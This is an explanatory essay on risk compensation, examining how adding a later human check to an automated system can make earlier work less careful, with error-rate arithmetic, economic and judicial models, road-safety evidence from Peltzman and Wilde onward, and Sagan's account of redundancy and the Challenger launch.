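# Risk compensation when human review is added to automated systems

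## What it means for a later check to make earlier work less careful

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks or less care because they have added protection, which cancels some or all of the protection's benefit. The idea became prominent through road safety research, in which the economist Sam Peltzman and the psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that drivers in safer cars take more risks. Similarly, when an organisation adds human review to an automated system, the people who build the system, run it or look at its output first may take less care because they know somebody else will look later.

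Suppose a benefits office uses an automated system to draft decisions on claims. A clerk reads each draft, corrects it where necessary and passes it on. After some embarrassing mistakes, the office appoints a second reviewer, who reads every decision after the clerk and before it goes out. Her review is a later check, which means any inspection, review or safeguard that acts on work after someone else has done or approved it. If everyone else works as carefully as before, fewer wrong decisions will reach claimants.

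Once a later check is added, the developers who build the system may test it on fewer kinds of claim, or release a version with weaknesses they would once have fixed. The operators, who manage the system from day to day, may feed it incomplete files or give the clerk less time for each case. The clerk, who is the first-line reviewer and so the first person to examine the system's output, may start to skim. Upstream relaxation occurs when any of these people become less careful because they know about the later check. A clerk who grows careless out of boredom is not an example, because he would have done so without the second reviewer, and removing that reviewer would not make him careful again.

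### How many errors get through

Let *e* be the upstream error rate, the share of decisions that are still wrong when they leave the clerk. Let *d* be the share of those wrong decisions that the second reviewer catches and corrects. An error that passes every check and reaches use is an escaped error, and the rate of escaped errors is

*e*(1 − *d*).

With *e* at 2% and *d* at 80%, 0.4% of decisions go out wrong. The rate was 2% before the second reviewer came, so the office expects a gain of 1.6 percentage points. If the upstream error rate then doubles to 4% and the second reviewer still catches 80% of errors, 0.8% of decisions go out wrong. That is better than 2%, but the office has lost 0.4 of the 1.6 points it expected. The lost share of the expected benefit, here 25%, is the offset. The check does net harm only if the upstream rate passes 10%, because the reviewer misses a fifth of errors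 and a fifth of 10% is the original 2%.

A weak check can offset only a much smaller increase in upstream errors. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of errors, the break-even upstream error rate is 2% divided by 0.7, or about 2.9%. If upstream errors doubled to 4%, claimants would be worse off than if the office had not appointed her.

| Share caught (*d*) | Upstream error rate (*e*) | Escaped errors | Offset |
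|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 0.4% | none |
| 80% | 4% | 0.8% | 25% |
| 80% | 8% | 1.6% | 75% |
| 80% | 10% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 30% | 2% | 1.4% | none |
| 30% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 30% | 4% | 2.8% | 233% |

Small lapses at two stages can produce an upstream error rate of 8% because their effects multiply. If 10% of the system's drafts are wrong and the clerk catches 80% of those, 2% of drafts are still wrong after his review. If the developers let the draft error rate rise to 20% and the clerk slips to catching 60%, 8% are still wrong. Either lapse alone would have doubled the original rate to 4%.

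The calculation also treats *d* as fixed, but it may not be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model checked financial figures in drafts by another. The experimenters truthfully told the reviewer what share of drafts were faulty, and it looked up more figures as that share rose. In 96% of 120 reviews it looked up either none or all nine of the figures, switching from none to all at a fault rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. A person who behaved like this would catch more errors as upstream work got worse, which would shrink the offset. But nobody tells the second reviewer in a benefits office that the clerk has begun to skim. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people reviewing AI drafts, *d* falls as *e* rises. When risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens and the reviewer's time becomes more valuable, so the best policy is to let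 more drafts of medium risk through unread.

Organisations seldom know what *d* is. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, reviewed human checking in high-hazard industries such as nuclear power and found widespread confidence in two-person and independent checks but little evidence that they work. The evidence is similar for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation, and a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Because they ran generic checks, the participants missed silent defects while feeling confident. These findings don't give a value for *d*, but they are a reason not to assume it is 80%.

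### Things that look like upstream relaxation

The later checker may be the one who slackens. Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, and a second reviewer who trusts the clerk may loaf even if the clerk's work does not change. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, combines the two effects when he asks whether anyone would take extra steps to check something that *n* people have already vetted and *m* more will vet afterwards. Only the *m* people still to come can make earlier work less careful; trust in the *n* who came before lowers *d* and does not change *e*. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which had been reviewed by more than 100 people and crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside-down. He suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason, but even if he is right,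 we cannot tell whether the earlier reviewers were counting on the later ones or the reverse.

Reviewers can also become less careful for reasons other than a later check. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their written comments fell by 22%, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined. This looks like habituation to the agents' work, and the comparison did not depend on whether anyone would check the code again.

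Some reductions in effort are sensible. If the second reviewer recalculates every payment, the clerk may stop doing sums and spend the time checking whether the claimant's documents are genuine, which the reviewer cannot see. The office's decisions then improve even though the clerk's arithmetic gets worse. In the economist Hal Varian's model of shared effort, *System Reliability and Free Riding*, when efforts simply add up, it is best for the person with the lowest cost of effort to do all the work. *Queue & AI* likewise finds that no review is best below some level of risk. Counting only the clerk's arithmetic mistakes would make a better division of labour look like reduced care. The
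 right measure is the total of errors that leave his desk, adjusted for the harm they do and the chance that someone will catch them later.

The office might also take on more work, or harder work, while remaining just as careful. If it decides 10,000 claims a year, an error rate of 2% produces 200 wrong decisions, and 0.4% produces 40. If the lower rate encourages it to extend the system to 50,000 claims, it will again make 200 wrong decisions, though nobody has become less careful. This is risk compensation in the broad sense. It is close to what the political scientist Scott Sagan calls overcompensation, which is taking on more dangerous activity in the belief that a backup makes it safe. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports an experiment with a similar result. Human oversight made people more willing to use automated recommendations, while the predictions became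 slightly less accurate, though the drop was not statistically significant. Unlike skimming by a clerk, this kind of growth produces extra decisions, so whether it is bad depends on what they are worth.

### Two rival predictions

The argument that a later check makes earlier work less careful is an old one about free riding. In Varian's model, two people each choose how much effort to put into a system, its reliability depends on their total effort, and the second person sees what the first has done before choosing. The second person then adds enough effort to reach the reliability she wants. An hour's work by the first person therefore saves the second an hour without improving the result, so the first often does best by doing nothing. Reliability is never higher than if both had chosen at the same time. It is lower when the person who cares more about reliability, relative to the cost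 of effort, goes first and leaves the work to someone who will settle for less. Varian therefore recommends that the person who cares less go first.

The result requires that one person's effort can replace another's. Varian finds no loss from people acting in turn when reliability depends on the least careful person. A second reviewer who can fix whatever the clerk missed is closer to the case where reliability depends on their combined effort.

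Models of courts, where the later check is an appeal, lead to similar conclusions. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, shows formally that appeals by losing parties allow even unbiased judges to put less effort into deciding correctly. There is also testimony from industry: Watson and Sides found over-reliance on two-person checks at a British nuclear operator, with staff who "believe someone else will spot any errors". They do not report how often those staff made errors before and after the checks began.

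The opposite prediction is that review makes people more careful because they expect to answer to a reviewer for their work. This is called the accountability effect. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) argues that appeals improve first decisions because the threat of appeal deters judges from straying too far from what society wants. If judges foresee which decisions would provoke an appeal and avoid making them, the threat works at little cost. Berlemann and Christmann (2016) studied the records of a German trial court in *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?* and found that judges put in less effort when an appeal was unlikely, which is consistent with this account.

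### Whether caught errors come back to their author

Both predictions can be right, in different offices. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, fit them into one expression. Let *H* be what an uncorrected error costs the person who made it, in conscience or in blame. Let *z* be what it costs that person when a reviewer catches the error. Without a later check, each error costs its author *H*. With a check that catches a share *d*, the expected cost is

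(1 − *d*)*H* + *dz*.

This is larger than *H* exactly when *z* is larger than *H*. So the check gives the author of the earlier work more reason for care if being caught is worse than letting an error through, and less reason if being caught is better. The paper is about criminal trials, and its full results are more complicated because accurate verdicts also deter crime. But the comparison of *z* with *H* applies to any pair of reviewers.

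If the second reviewer quietly repairs the clerk's mistakes, *z* is zero. With *d* at 80%, an error then matters a fifth as much to the clerk as it did before. A clerk who cares about claimants and little about his reputation has the most reason to relax, because claimants are now safer. How far he relaxes is an empirical question. If his error rate rises in exact inverse proportion to how much an error matters to him, it goes from *e* to *e*/(1 − *d*), escaped errors return to *e*, and the check achieves nothing, however strong it is. A smaller rise preserves some of the benefit, and a larger one lets through more errors than before the check was added.

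*Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (Feess and Sarel, 2018) reports an experiment that tested part of this reasoning. The findings support the view that reputational loss from a reversal raises effort. In the paper's model, appeals raise a trial judge's effort if the higher court's accuracy depends strongly on how well the judge did the original work. Similarly, a clerk cannot so easily leave the work to a second reviewer who has only the clerk's notes to go on.

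*Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026), a preliminary theoretical paper, shows why holding everyone responsible for the final result does little to encourage careful early work when review is good. Suppose that careful work makes a clerk's decision 10 percentage points more likely to be right, and that the second reviewer repairs 80% of wrong decisions and never spoils a correct one. The clerk's care then makes the final decision only 2 points more likely to be right, so a bonus for correct final decisions hardly rewards it. But his care makes his decision 8 points more likely to agree with the final one. In this example, agreement is the better measure of care when review repairs more than half of all mistakes. If the second reviewer approves everything she receives, the two decisions always agree, whether or not the clerk was careful.

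Commercial contracts can return the cost of defects to the supplier more directly. Baiman, Fischer and Rajan (2000), in *Information, Contracting, and Quality Costs*, model a supplier who tries to prevent defects and a buyer who inspects for them. In their model, quality improves when the contract can refer to the inspection results. Contracts can also put too much pressure on the supplier. In *Vendor Certification and Appraisal*, a supplier who pays a penalty for each defect the buyer finds is tempted to inspect everything beforehand, which causes delay and other costs that the buyer would rather avoid.

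The ideal charge also doesn't always keep care at its old level. *Efficient Teamwork* gives the example of a builder laying railway track, with a 1% chance of a failure that would cause a loss of 10,000. An inspector finds and repairs 99% of failures, at 100 each. The scheme charges the builder 199 for each failure, even when the inspector repairs it, because that is the average cost of a failure with an inspector (99 for repairs and 100 for misses). Since a failure would have cost 10,000 without the inspector, it would be reasonable to spend less on preventing one now. Good management can therefore allow less careful work to partly offset the benefit of a check.

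Where researchers have looked, people often seem to fix problems without reporting them. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The nurses responded to 93% of the problems they met by doing what was needed to continue, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. They drew attention to the problem in the other 7%. One nurse who did telephone another unit about a colleague's mistake began by saying that she did not want to get anyone in trouble. Of the 194 failures, 166 were obstacles such as missing supplies or information, rather than the kind of error a clerk makes. The researchers found that the people who caused a failure rarely heard about it, but they did not measure whether the departments responsible had grown careless.

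Silence also leaves the benefits clerk to guess how good the second reviewer is. He decides how careful to be based on his estimate of *d*, the share of his errors she catches, and if that estimate is too high, more errors get through than he expects. If he believes she catches 80% of his mistakes, he may let his error rate double from 2% to 4% and think the claimants are still well protected. If she catches only 30%, then 2.8% of decisions go out wrong, compared with 2% before she was appointed.

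## Drivers and safer cars: Peltzman, Wilde and their critics

When cars become safer, drivers face a choice like the clerk's. They can drive as before and keep all the extra protection, or give up some of it by driving faster or paying less attention. Reviewers may not respond as drivers do, but road safety is a good source of measurements because governments made safety equipment compulsory on known dates and officials counted the deaths before and after.

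Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, trace the idea to Lave and Weber in 1970. According to Vrolix's (2006) research review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Lave and Weber were weighing the costs and benefits of safety features in 1968 cars and noted that a driver could give up some of the extra safety to arrive sooner. In 1975 Sam Peltzman built this point into a model and tested it on American accident records.

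### Peltzman's model

The driver in Peltzman's model wants to stay alive, but he also wants what Peltzman called driving intensity, which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. More intensity brings a higher chance of death. Equipment that makes crashes less deadly reduces this risk, so the driver speeds up, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. He ends up less safe than he would have been with the equipment at his old speed, though he may still be safer than he was without it.

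The model does not predict how much faster the driver will go. The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib in 2023, compares this to shopping. When a price falls, people buy more, but not always so much more that they spend more in total.

Suppose that new equipment cuts the risk to people in cars by 20% at any given intensity. It doesn't protect pedestrians, whose risk rises in proportion to intensity. Suppose also that people in cars make up four-fifths of road deaths. Each quantity in the table starts at 100.

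| | Driving intensity | Deaths in cars | Pedestrian deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the equipment | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With it, same driving | 100 | 80 | 100 | 84 |
| With it, 10% more intensity | 110 | 88 | 110 | 92 |
| With it, 19% more intensity | 119 | 95 | 119 | 100 |
| With it, 25% more intensity | 125 | 100 | 125 | 105 |

If intensity rises by 19%, total deaths return to their old level and the offset is 100%. People in cars are still a little safer than before, but pedestrians are in more danger. So a law can fail to reduce deaths even though drivers lose only part of the protection it gives them.

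Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, also objects to treating the faster driving as pure loss, because it saves time. Peltzman asked only whether the law had achieved its goal of reducing deaths and injuries.

### Projecting the death rate forward

American rules of the mid-1960s required seat belts, steering columns that absorb energy, windscreens that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. To judge these rules, Peltzman needed to estimate how many people would have died without them. He used data from 1947 until the rules began to estimate how the death rate had varied with alcohol, the presence of young drivers, speed, the cost of accidents, income and a time trend. He then extended this relationship to 1972 and compared the projected death rate with the actual one.

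Peltzman found no reduction in the overall death rate, which meant the offset was virtually complete. Deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had increased. A comparison across states led him to the same conclusion.

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) measured deaths and accidents without observing anyone drive. He inferred the change in behaviour from the gap between the number of lives engineers expected to save and the number saved, and concluded, fairly cautiously, that the evidence broadly fitted some increase in risk-taking. Accounts of the result differ a little. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls finding that there were more accidents but each did less harm, so the number of drivers killed did not change. According to Henderson, deaths in cars fell while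 deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists rose.

The result depends on the projection, and a small error in the projected annual decline compounds over time. Suppose that without the rules the death rate would have fallen by 2% a year, but the equation predicts a fall of 3.5%. After seven years the projected rate is about 10% too low. If the equipment really had cut deaths by 10%, the projected and actual rates would match, and the equipment would seem to have had no effect.

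An early paper, *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study (1) The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, reconstructed Peltzman's equations for the years before the safety rules and found them too unstable to use for prediction. It also found that some of the variables were arbitrary choices, some were correlated with one another, and important ones were missing. The comparisons across states and over time gave conflicting results about important factors. Peltzman published a reply to the critique.

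Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, also attacked the behavioural assumptions. He doubted that drivers' demand for risk rises when crashes become less harmful, and argued that the evidence did not support this idea. He also pointed to other researchers' findings, which Peltzman had not considered, that seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. These findings don't settle the matter by themselves, because drivers with safer cars might also crash more often. For Peltzman to be right, the increase in crashes had to be large enough to cancel the protection.

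Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, estimated the effect again with data up to 1981. They modelled deaths in cars separately from deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, and added variables that Peltzman had left out, including the average weight of cars and the shares of driving on rural roads and on motorways. They found some evidence that riskier driving had increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but they estimated that this increase was much too small to cancel the lives saved inside cars.

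Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the response. Crandall and Graham do dispute only the size, but Robertson also rejected the theory of driver behaviour.

### Wilde's target level of risk

Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in his theory of risk homeostasis. It treats driving as a feedback loop in which people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a level they accept.

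The loop begins with the risk a driver perceives. He compares it with his target, the risk he is willing to accept, which depends on what he expects to gain or lose from different ways of driving. If the risk seems lower than his target, he speeds up, follows more closely or sets off in worse weather, and if it seems higher, he does the reverse. All drivers' choices together produce the accident rate, which after a delay changes how risky driving feels.

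A thermostat works in much the same way. Opening a window cools the room until the heating makes up the difference, and only turning the dial changes the temperature for good. Wilde thought that better brakes, roads and driving skills likewise reduce accidents only temporarily, and that accidents fall permanently only when people become less willing to take risks. He proposed rewarding safe behaviour and accident-free driving, and punishing unsafe behaviour and accidents.

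In Peltzman's model, drivers accept risk in order to go faster, so a safety measure can leave their total risk higher, lower or unchanged. In Wilde's model, drivers regulate the risk itself, so in the long run they offset virtually 100% of the benefit of any measure that doesn't change their target level of risk. A finding that drivers offset a third of a safety benefit would support Peltzman's model and contradict Wilde's.

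The favourite example of Wilde's supporters is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their earlier level over about a year. Wilde argues that drivers overestimated the danger, took great care, and relaxed as they learned the real risk. The figures fit his theory, but they also fit the more ordinary idea that people are careful while something is unfamiliar, which does not require a fixed target level of risk.

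Critics say the theory is hard to falsify because Wilde did not explain how people set their targets or how a researcher could measure them. Without a separate measure of the target, a supporter can explain a lasting fall in accidents after a new safety measure by saying that the target fell too, and a return to the earlier accident rate by saying that the target stayed the same.

Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, argues that the theory was once testable and failed. American deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and he calculates that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours would remove the difference. Deaths also vary greatly between types of road. Evans says that as such evidence accumulated, supporters reinterpreted the theory until it made no observable predictions. He allows that drivers may keep some inner feeling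 of safety constant, but this would not predict how many people will die.

He also doubts that most people want risk. Some drivers seek speed for excitement, but he thinks most would choose no risk if they could. He doubts the economic model too, because people who have just waited for a slow lift and strolled across a car park seem unlikely to be weighing a few seconds saved on the road against a chance of death.

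Wilde's theory still has practical uses. *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator* (2026) describes a computer test based on the theory, in which people see 24 traffic situations and press a key when a manoeuvre becomes too dangerous. The test can show that some people accept more risk than others, but not that they return to the same level of risk after their vehicle becomes safer, which is the disputed part of the theory.

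### Anti-lock brakes and the Munich taxis

Death counts are poor evidence of why people drive as they do, so some researchers have measured the driving itself. Anti-lock brakes were a good opportunity for this. They stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer, and they generally shorten the stopping distance. They clearly worked on test tracks, and one forecast, based on German crash records, was that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

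Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested Wilde's prediction that anti-lock brakes would not improve safety in the long run. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without the brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Random assignment matters because German insurers had also found more crashes among cars with anti-lock brakes, but riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy them.

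The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, braked very hard more often, kept to their lanes less accurately, and more often got into situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. The researchers identified six ways drivers offset the safety benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

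Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing a complete offset, but a taxi fleet has few severe crashes, so a reduction of 10 to 15% would be easy to miss. Evans notes that the crashes that seemed to result from riskier driving were less serious than those the brakes prevented, so he counts the system as a partial success. But in a later year of accidents at the same company, the researchers found no difference in severity, and the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads. The evidence that drivers changed their behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they cancelled the entire benefit.

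Other studies also found that drivers behaved differently with anti-lock brakes. Sagberg and colleagues (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, filmed taxis travelling between Oslo and its airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h. The study did not randomly assign drivers to taxis, so the two groups of drivers might have differed to begin with. In a Canadian experiment with 81 people, Grant and Smiley found that those who had been shown the extra control that anti-lock brakes provide drove faster through a curve than those who had not. This suggests that people drove differently partly because they knew about the protection.

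Experiments with other equipment give a clearer idea of how much drivers compensate. Evans and Herman asked people to judge the last moment at which they would pull out across the path of an approaching car, with the waiting car set to either strong or weak acceleration. With strong acceleration, drivers could have accepted a gap 0.50 seconds shorter without reducing their safety margin. They accepted one 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the potential safety gain. Swedish drivers with studded tyres also took a curve faster than drivers without them, but they still had a larger margin before skidding.

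Crash records are harder to interpret. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle in front and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. They were most likely hit more often because a car that stops quickly surprises the driver behind, whose brakes are worse. That would happen even if nobody had become less careful, so the two effects could nearly cancel without risk compensation. On dry roads, they found that cars with anti-lock brakes had 23% more crashes into a moving vehicle ahead, which is harder to explain without riskier driving.

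### Seat belts

Researchers who measured driving directly found much less change with seat belts than with brakes. If all protection encourages risk, the two should produce similar responses, because belts reduce front-seat occupants' chance of death by 40 to 50% and everyone who wears one knows about the protection.

In the field studies that Evans reviewed, drivers who began wearing belts because the law required it drove much as the researchers estimated that non-wearers did. A test-track study also found no consistent change in speed when people put belts on or took them off. Evans combined these findings with the number of lives saved and judged that the effect of belt laws was between 10% less and 20% more than engineers would expect. He suggested that it could be more because fastening a belt reminds drivers that they might crash.

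Two experiments point the other way. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts round a racing course, and those who began without a belt and then put one on went faster. People on a racing course are trying to go fast, so this is weak evidence about ordinary driving. Janssen's study, published three years after Evans's review, is harder to reconcile with it. On a 105 km motorway route in the Netherlands, people who did not normally wear belts, the group that belt laws affect, drove faster when they had to wear them. In a follow-up, new wearers were still driving faster and were also more inclined to follow other cars closely.

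The casualty figures look more like Peltzman's pattern. Britain made belts compulsory on 31 January 1983. Harvey and Durbin examined monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984 and found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They ruled out neither risk compensation nor other causes. Adams compared the pedestrians and cyclists hit by vehicles covered by the law with those hit by exempt vehicles, which should remove the effects of weather or the economy. His results also suggested compensation. Shannon and Szatmari then allowed for changes in how far each kind of vehicle travelled, and part of the increase disappeared. Dulisse revised both analyses and put the increase in injured pedestrians and cyclists at 7 to 13%.

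In the United States, Evans and Graham (a different Evans) studied all 50 states from 1975 to 1987. Belt laws reduced deaths among people in cars by about 8%, in line with engineers' predictions, so they rejected risk homeostasis. They also found that pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3% in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else. This pattern is odd if drivers were compensating for wearing belts, because weak enforcement should lead fewer people to wear them.

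A seat-belt law only helps people who were not already wearing belts and who obey it. A fall in deaths of only 8% therefore need not mean that people drove less safely, although some researchers have interpreted such disappointing results that way. If belts cut the risk of death by 45% and a law raises the share of people wearing them from 30% to 50%, deaths in cars should fall by about 10% even if everyone drives as before.

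Vrolix lists many more studies that found that drivers offset some of the benefit of seat belts, but she chose them because they favoured the hypothesis, so their number is not a fair measure of the overall evidence. Taken together, the studies make it plausible that belt laws led some people to drive slightly less safely, but they give little support to the idea that drivers cancelled the benefit.

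### Hedlund's four conditions

Brakes and belts differ in what the driver notices from day to day. In a lecture at an injury prevention conference in New Delhi in 2000, James Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging when people are likely to compensate.

The first is that people notice the measure. They cannot respond to protection they do not know about, and Evans knew of no case in which an invisible safety change, such as beams inside car doors, had produced a measurable response. Hedlund thought compensation especially likely when the change gives immediate feedback, as brakes and studded tyres do.

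The measure must also affect the person. It may make driving physically easier, as better brakes do, or less comfortable, as a helmet does for some motorcyclists. It may also change drivers' attitudes or make them feel safer. Only some people will feel safer after a change, so the same measure can produce different responses.

The third condition is a motive to behave differently. A driver who is late, for example, has more reason to speed than one who is enjoying the scenery. Hedlund regarded motivation, which includes needs, preferences and habits as well as deliberate choices, as the key to most arguments about risk compensation. Motor racing is an extreme case because drivers have a great deal to gain from speed. Henderson cites a 2010 study in which Pope and Tollison found that compulsory head and neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car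 series, while the number of accidents per race rose. With such a strong motive, racing drivers may respond even to equipment that only matters in a crash.

Finally, people must be free to change what they do. Drivers have a lot of freedom because nobody enforces traffic laws strictly enough to control every decision about speed and distance. Hedlund argued that under such tight control, drivers could not compensate even if they wanted to.

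He argued that people will probably not change their behaviour if any one of the conditions is missing. He did not weight the conditions, so they cannot be used to predict whether an offset will be 10% or 90%. They do help explain why drivers respond more to better brakes than to seat belts. Both are easy to notice, but drivers feel the effect of better brakes on every journey, whereas a belt makes a difference only in a crash they do not expect to have. Evans compares this with crime, where the chance of being caught influences people more than the severity of the punishment.

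The evidence on airbags, which also work only in a crash, is mixed. The Oslo researchers found less compensation for airbags than for anti-lock brakes, as this reasoning would suggest, but American insurance records contain signs of a response. Hoffer and Millner examined 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag and found that injury claims had risen relative to other cars for 16 of them. Peterson and colleagues later analysed four pairs of years and found an increase in two and no effect in the other two. Insurance records cannot show whether the same people began to drive differently or different people bought the cars.

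### Driver assistance

Newer equipment takes over part of the driving, so drivers can offset its safety benefit by paying less attention as well as by going faster. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set time gap behind the vehicle ahead. Rudin-Brown and Parker put 18 drivers on a test track and asked them to brake whenever they saw the brake lights of the car in front. With the system on, they responded within a safe time about a third less often. In a study by Stanton and colleagues, 4 of 12 drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed. They had not been driving faster or following more closely than without it, so measuring only speed and distance would have shown no compensation.

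There is still little evidence about long-term use. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) describes four-week trials of partial automation on motorways and similar roads, in which distraction and hands-off driving became more likely over the weeks. The cars used systems from 2017, and newer ones monitor the driver differently. The increase could also come from boredom or habit, as with the code reviewers who approved more of the AI agents' changes over time. *Classifying Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS) Activation from Multimodal Driving Data* (2025) states that most research on driver assistance has taken place in simulators or under controlled conditions and may not apply to ordinary roads.

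National records avoid that problem, but the people who own safer cars may again differ from other drivers. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) matched a year of Israeli speeding tickets with records of three car safety systems. Cars with the systems had more speeding tickets overall. When the researchers used parking tickets to identify people prone to breaking traffic rules, the association remained only in that group. If the systems did cause the speeding, most of the compensation came from people already inclined to break the rules, which an average for all drivers would hide.

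## Nuclear guards, the Challenger launch and the Minot warheads: Sagan's argument

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by Scott Sagan, extends the idea of risk compensation to organisations, where guards or inspectors may provide the protection while managers decide how much dangerous work to take on. In the road studies, by contrast, the person who gains the protection also decides how to use it.

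After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear facilities needed more guards and patrols, and emergency efforts to deploy them began immediately. Sagan understood why leaders wanted the public to see them acting, but warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

The case for extra guards rests on redundancy: having more than one way to do a job, so that all of them must fail before the system does. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, which reprints long passages from Sagan's paper, gives the example of a car with two independent brake circuits. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, both will fail 1 time in 100, and a third circuit cuts this to 1 in 1,000. Sagan describes three ways adding backups can fail to help this much, or even make things worse.

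### Common-mode failure, shirking and overcompensation

A common-mode failure is a single fault that disables every component at once. Sagan's example is an airliner's engines. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them, and he assumes that 40% of engine failures are explosions of this kind. If the aircraft can fly on any one engine and each engine has a 10% chance of failing, a figure set unrealistically high to simplify the arithmetic, the chance of losing the aircraft is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Among guards, the equivalent danger is an insider, because each recruit might be working for the attackers.

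Social shirking is social loafing by people who believe others will make up for it. Sagan thinks safety engineers rarely consider it because they took the theory of redundancy from machines. A pump works just as well when there is a spare, but guards may each watch less closely because they know others are watching too.

Overcompensation also depends on people knowing about the backup, especially those who control the dangerous activity. Most organisations are under pressure both to produce and to stay safe. When a backup seems to reduce the danger, managers can take advantage of it to produce more, for example by running a plant harder or operating in worse conditions. A site can therefore become harder to defend even if its guards are as careful as ever. In a small mechanical example from *With safety and security, more can be less*, people who know that a machine has a second limit detector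 become willing to run it past the first.

Like Peltzman's driver, a manager who overcompensates might give up only part of the extra safety, but if he is wrong about the backup, he can end up with much more risk than he started with. Suppose a seal fails 1 time in 100 in mild weather and 1 time in 10 in the cold. Two independent seals would both fail in the cold 1 time in 100, the same as one seal in mild weather, so a manager who used to operate only in mild weather might decide that cold weather is now acceptable. But if cold stiffens both seals together, causing a common-mode failure, the true risk could be close to 1 in 10, ten times what he thinks he accepted.

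### The night before the Challenger launch

Sagan's main example of this structure is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that hot gas had escaped through a joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand solid rocket motor.

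Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these joints. When the motor ignited, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts. If that ring did not seal, the pressure would reach the secondary ring and push it into place. Cold rubber is slower to spring into a gap, and the forecast on the evening before the launch was for exceptional cold. In a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster programme, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching.

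According to Sagan, all four senior Thiokol managers initially supported a delay but changed their minds after a Marshall official reminded them of the secondary ring. One manager later recalled that they had been concentrating on whether the primary ring would move in time. When they asked what would happen if it did not, "the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat". A Marshall official, describing the general belief, said that in the worst case "we had faith in the secondary". Thiokol also wrote in its recommendation to launch, reproduced by the Rogers Commission, that pressure would reach the secondary ring before the metal parts moved out of position.

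Sagan concludes that the managers behaved like drivers with better safety equipment. They believed the second ring let them launch in colder weather without raising the risk of disaster. They did not consider that the cold could disable both rings, a failure no test had ever shown.

Sagan prefers this explanation to two others. The first is that officials knowingly took a greater risk because they were under pressure to launch. He objects that they knew cold could affect the rings, discussed the danger that evening and followed NASA's rules for analysing it.

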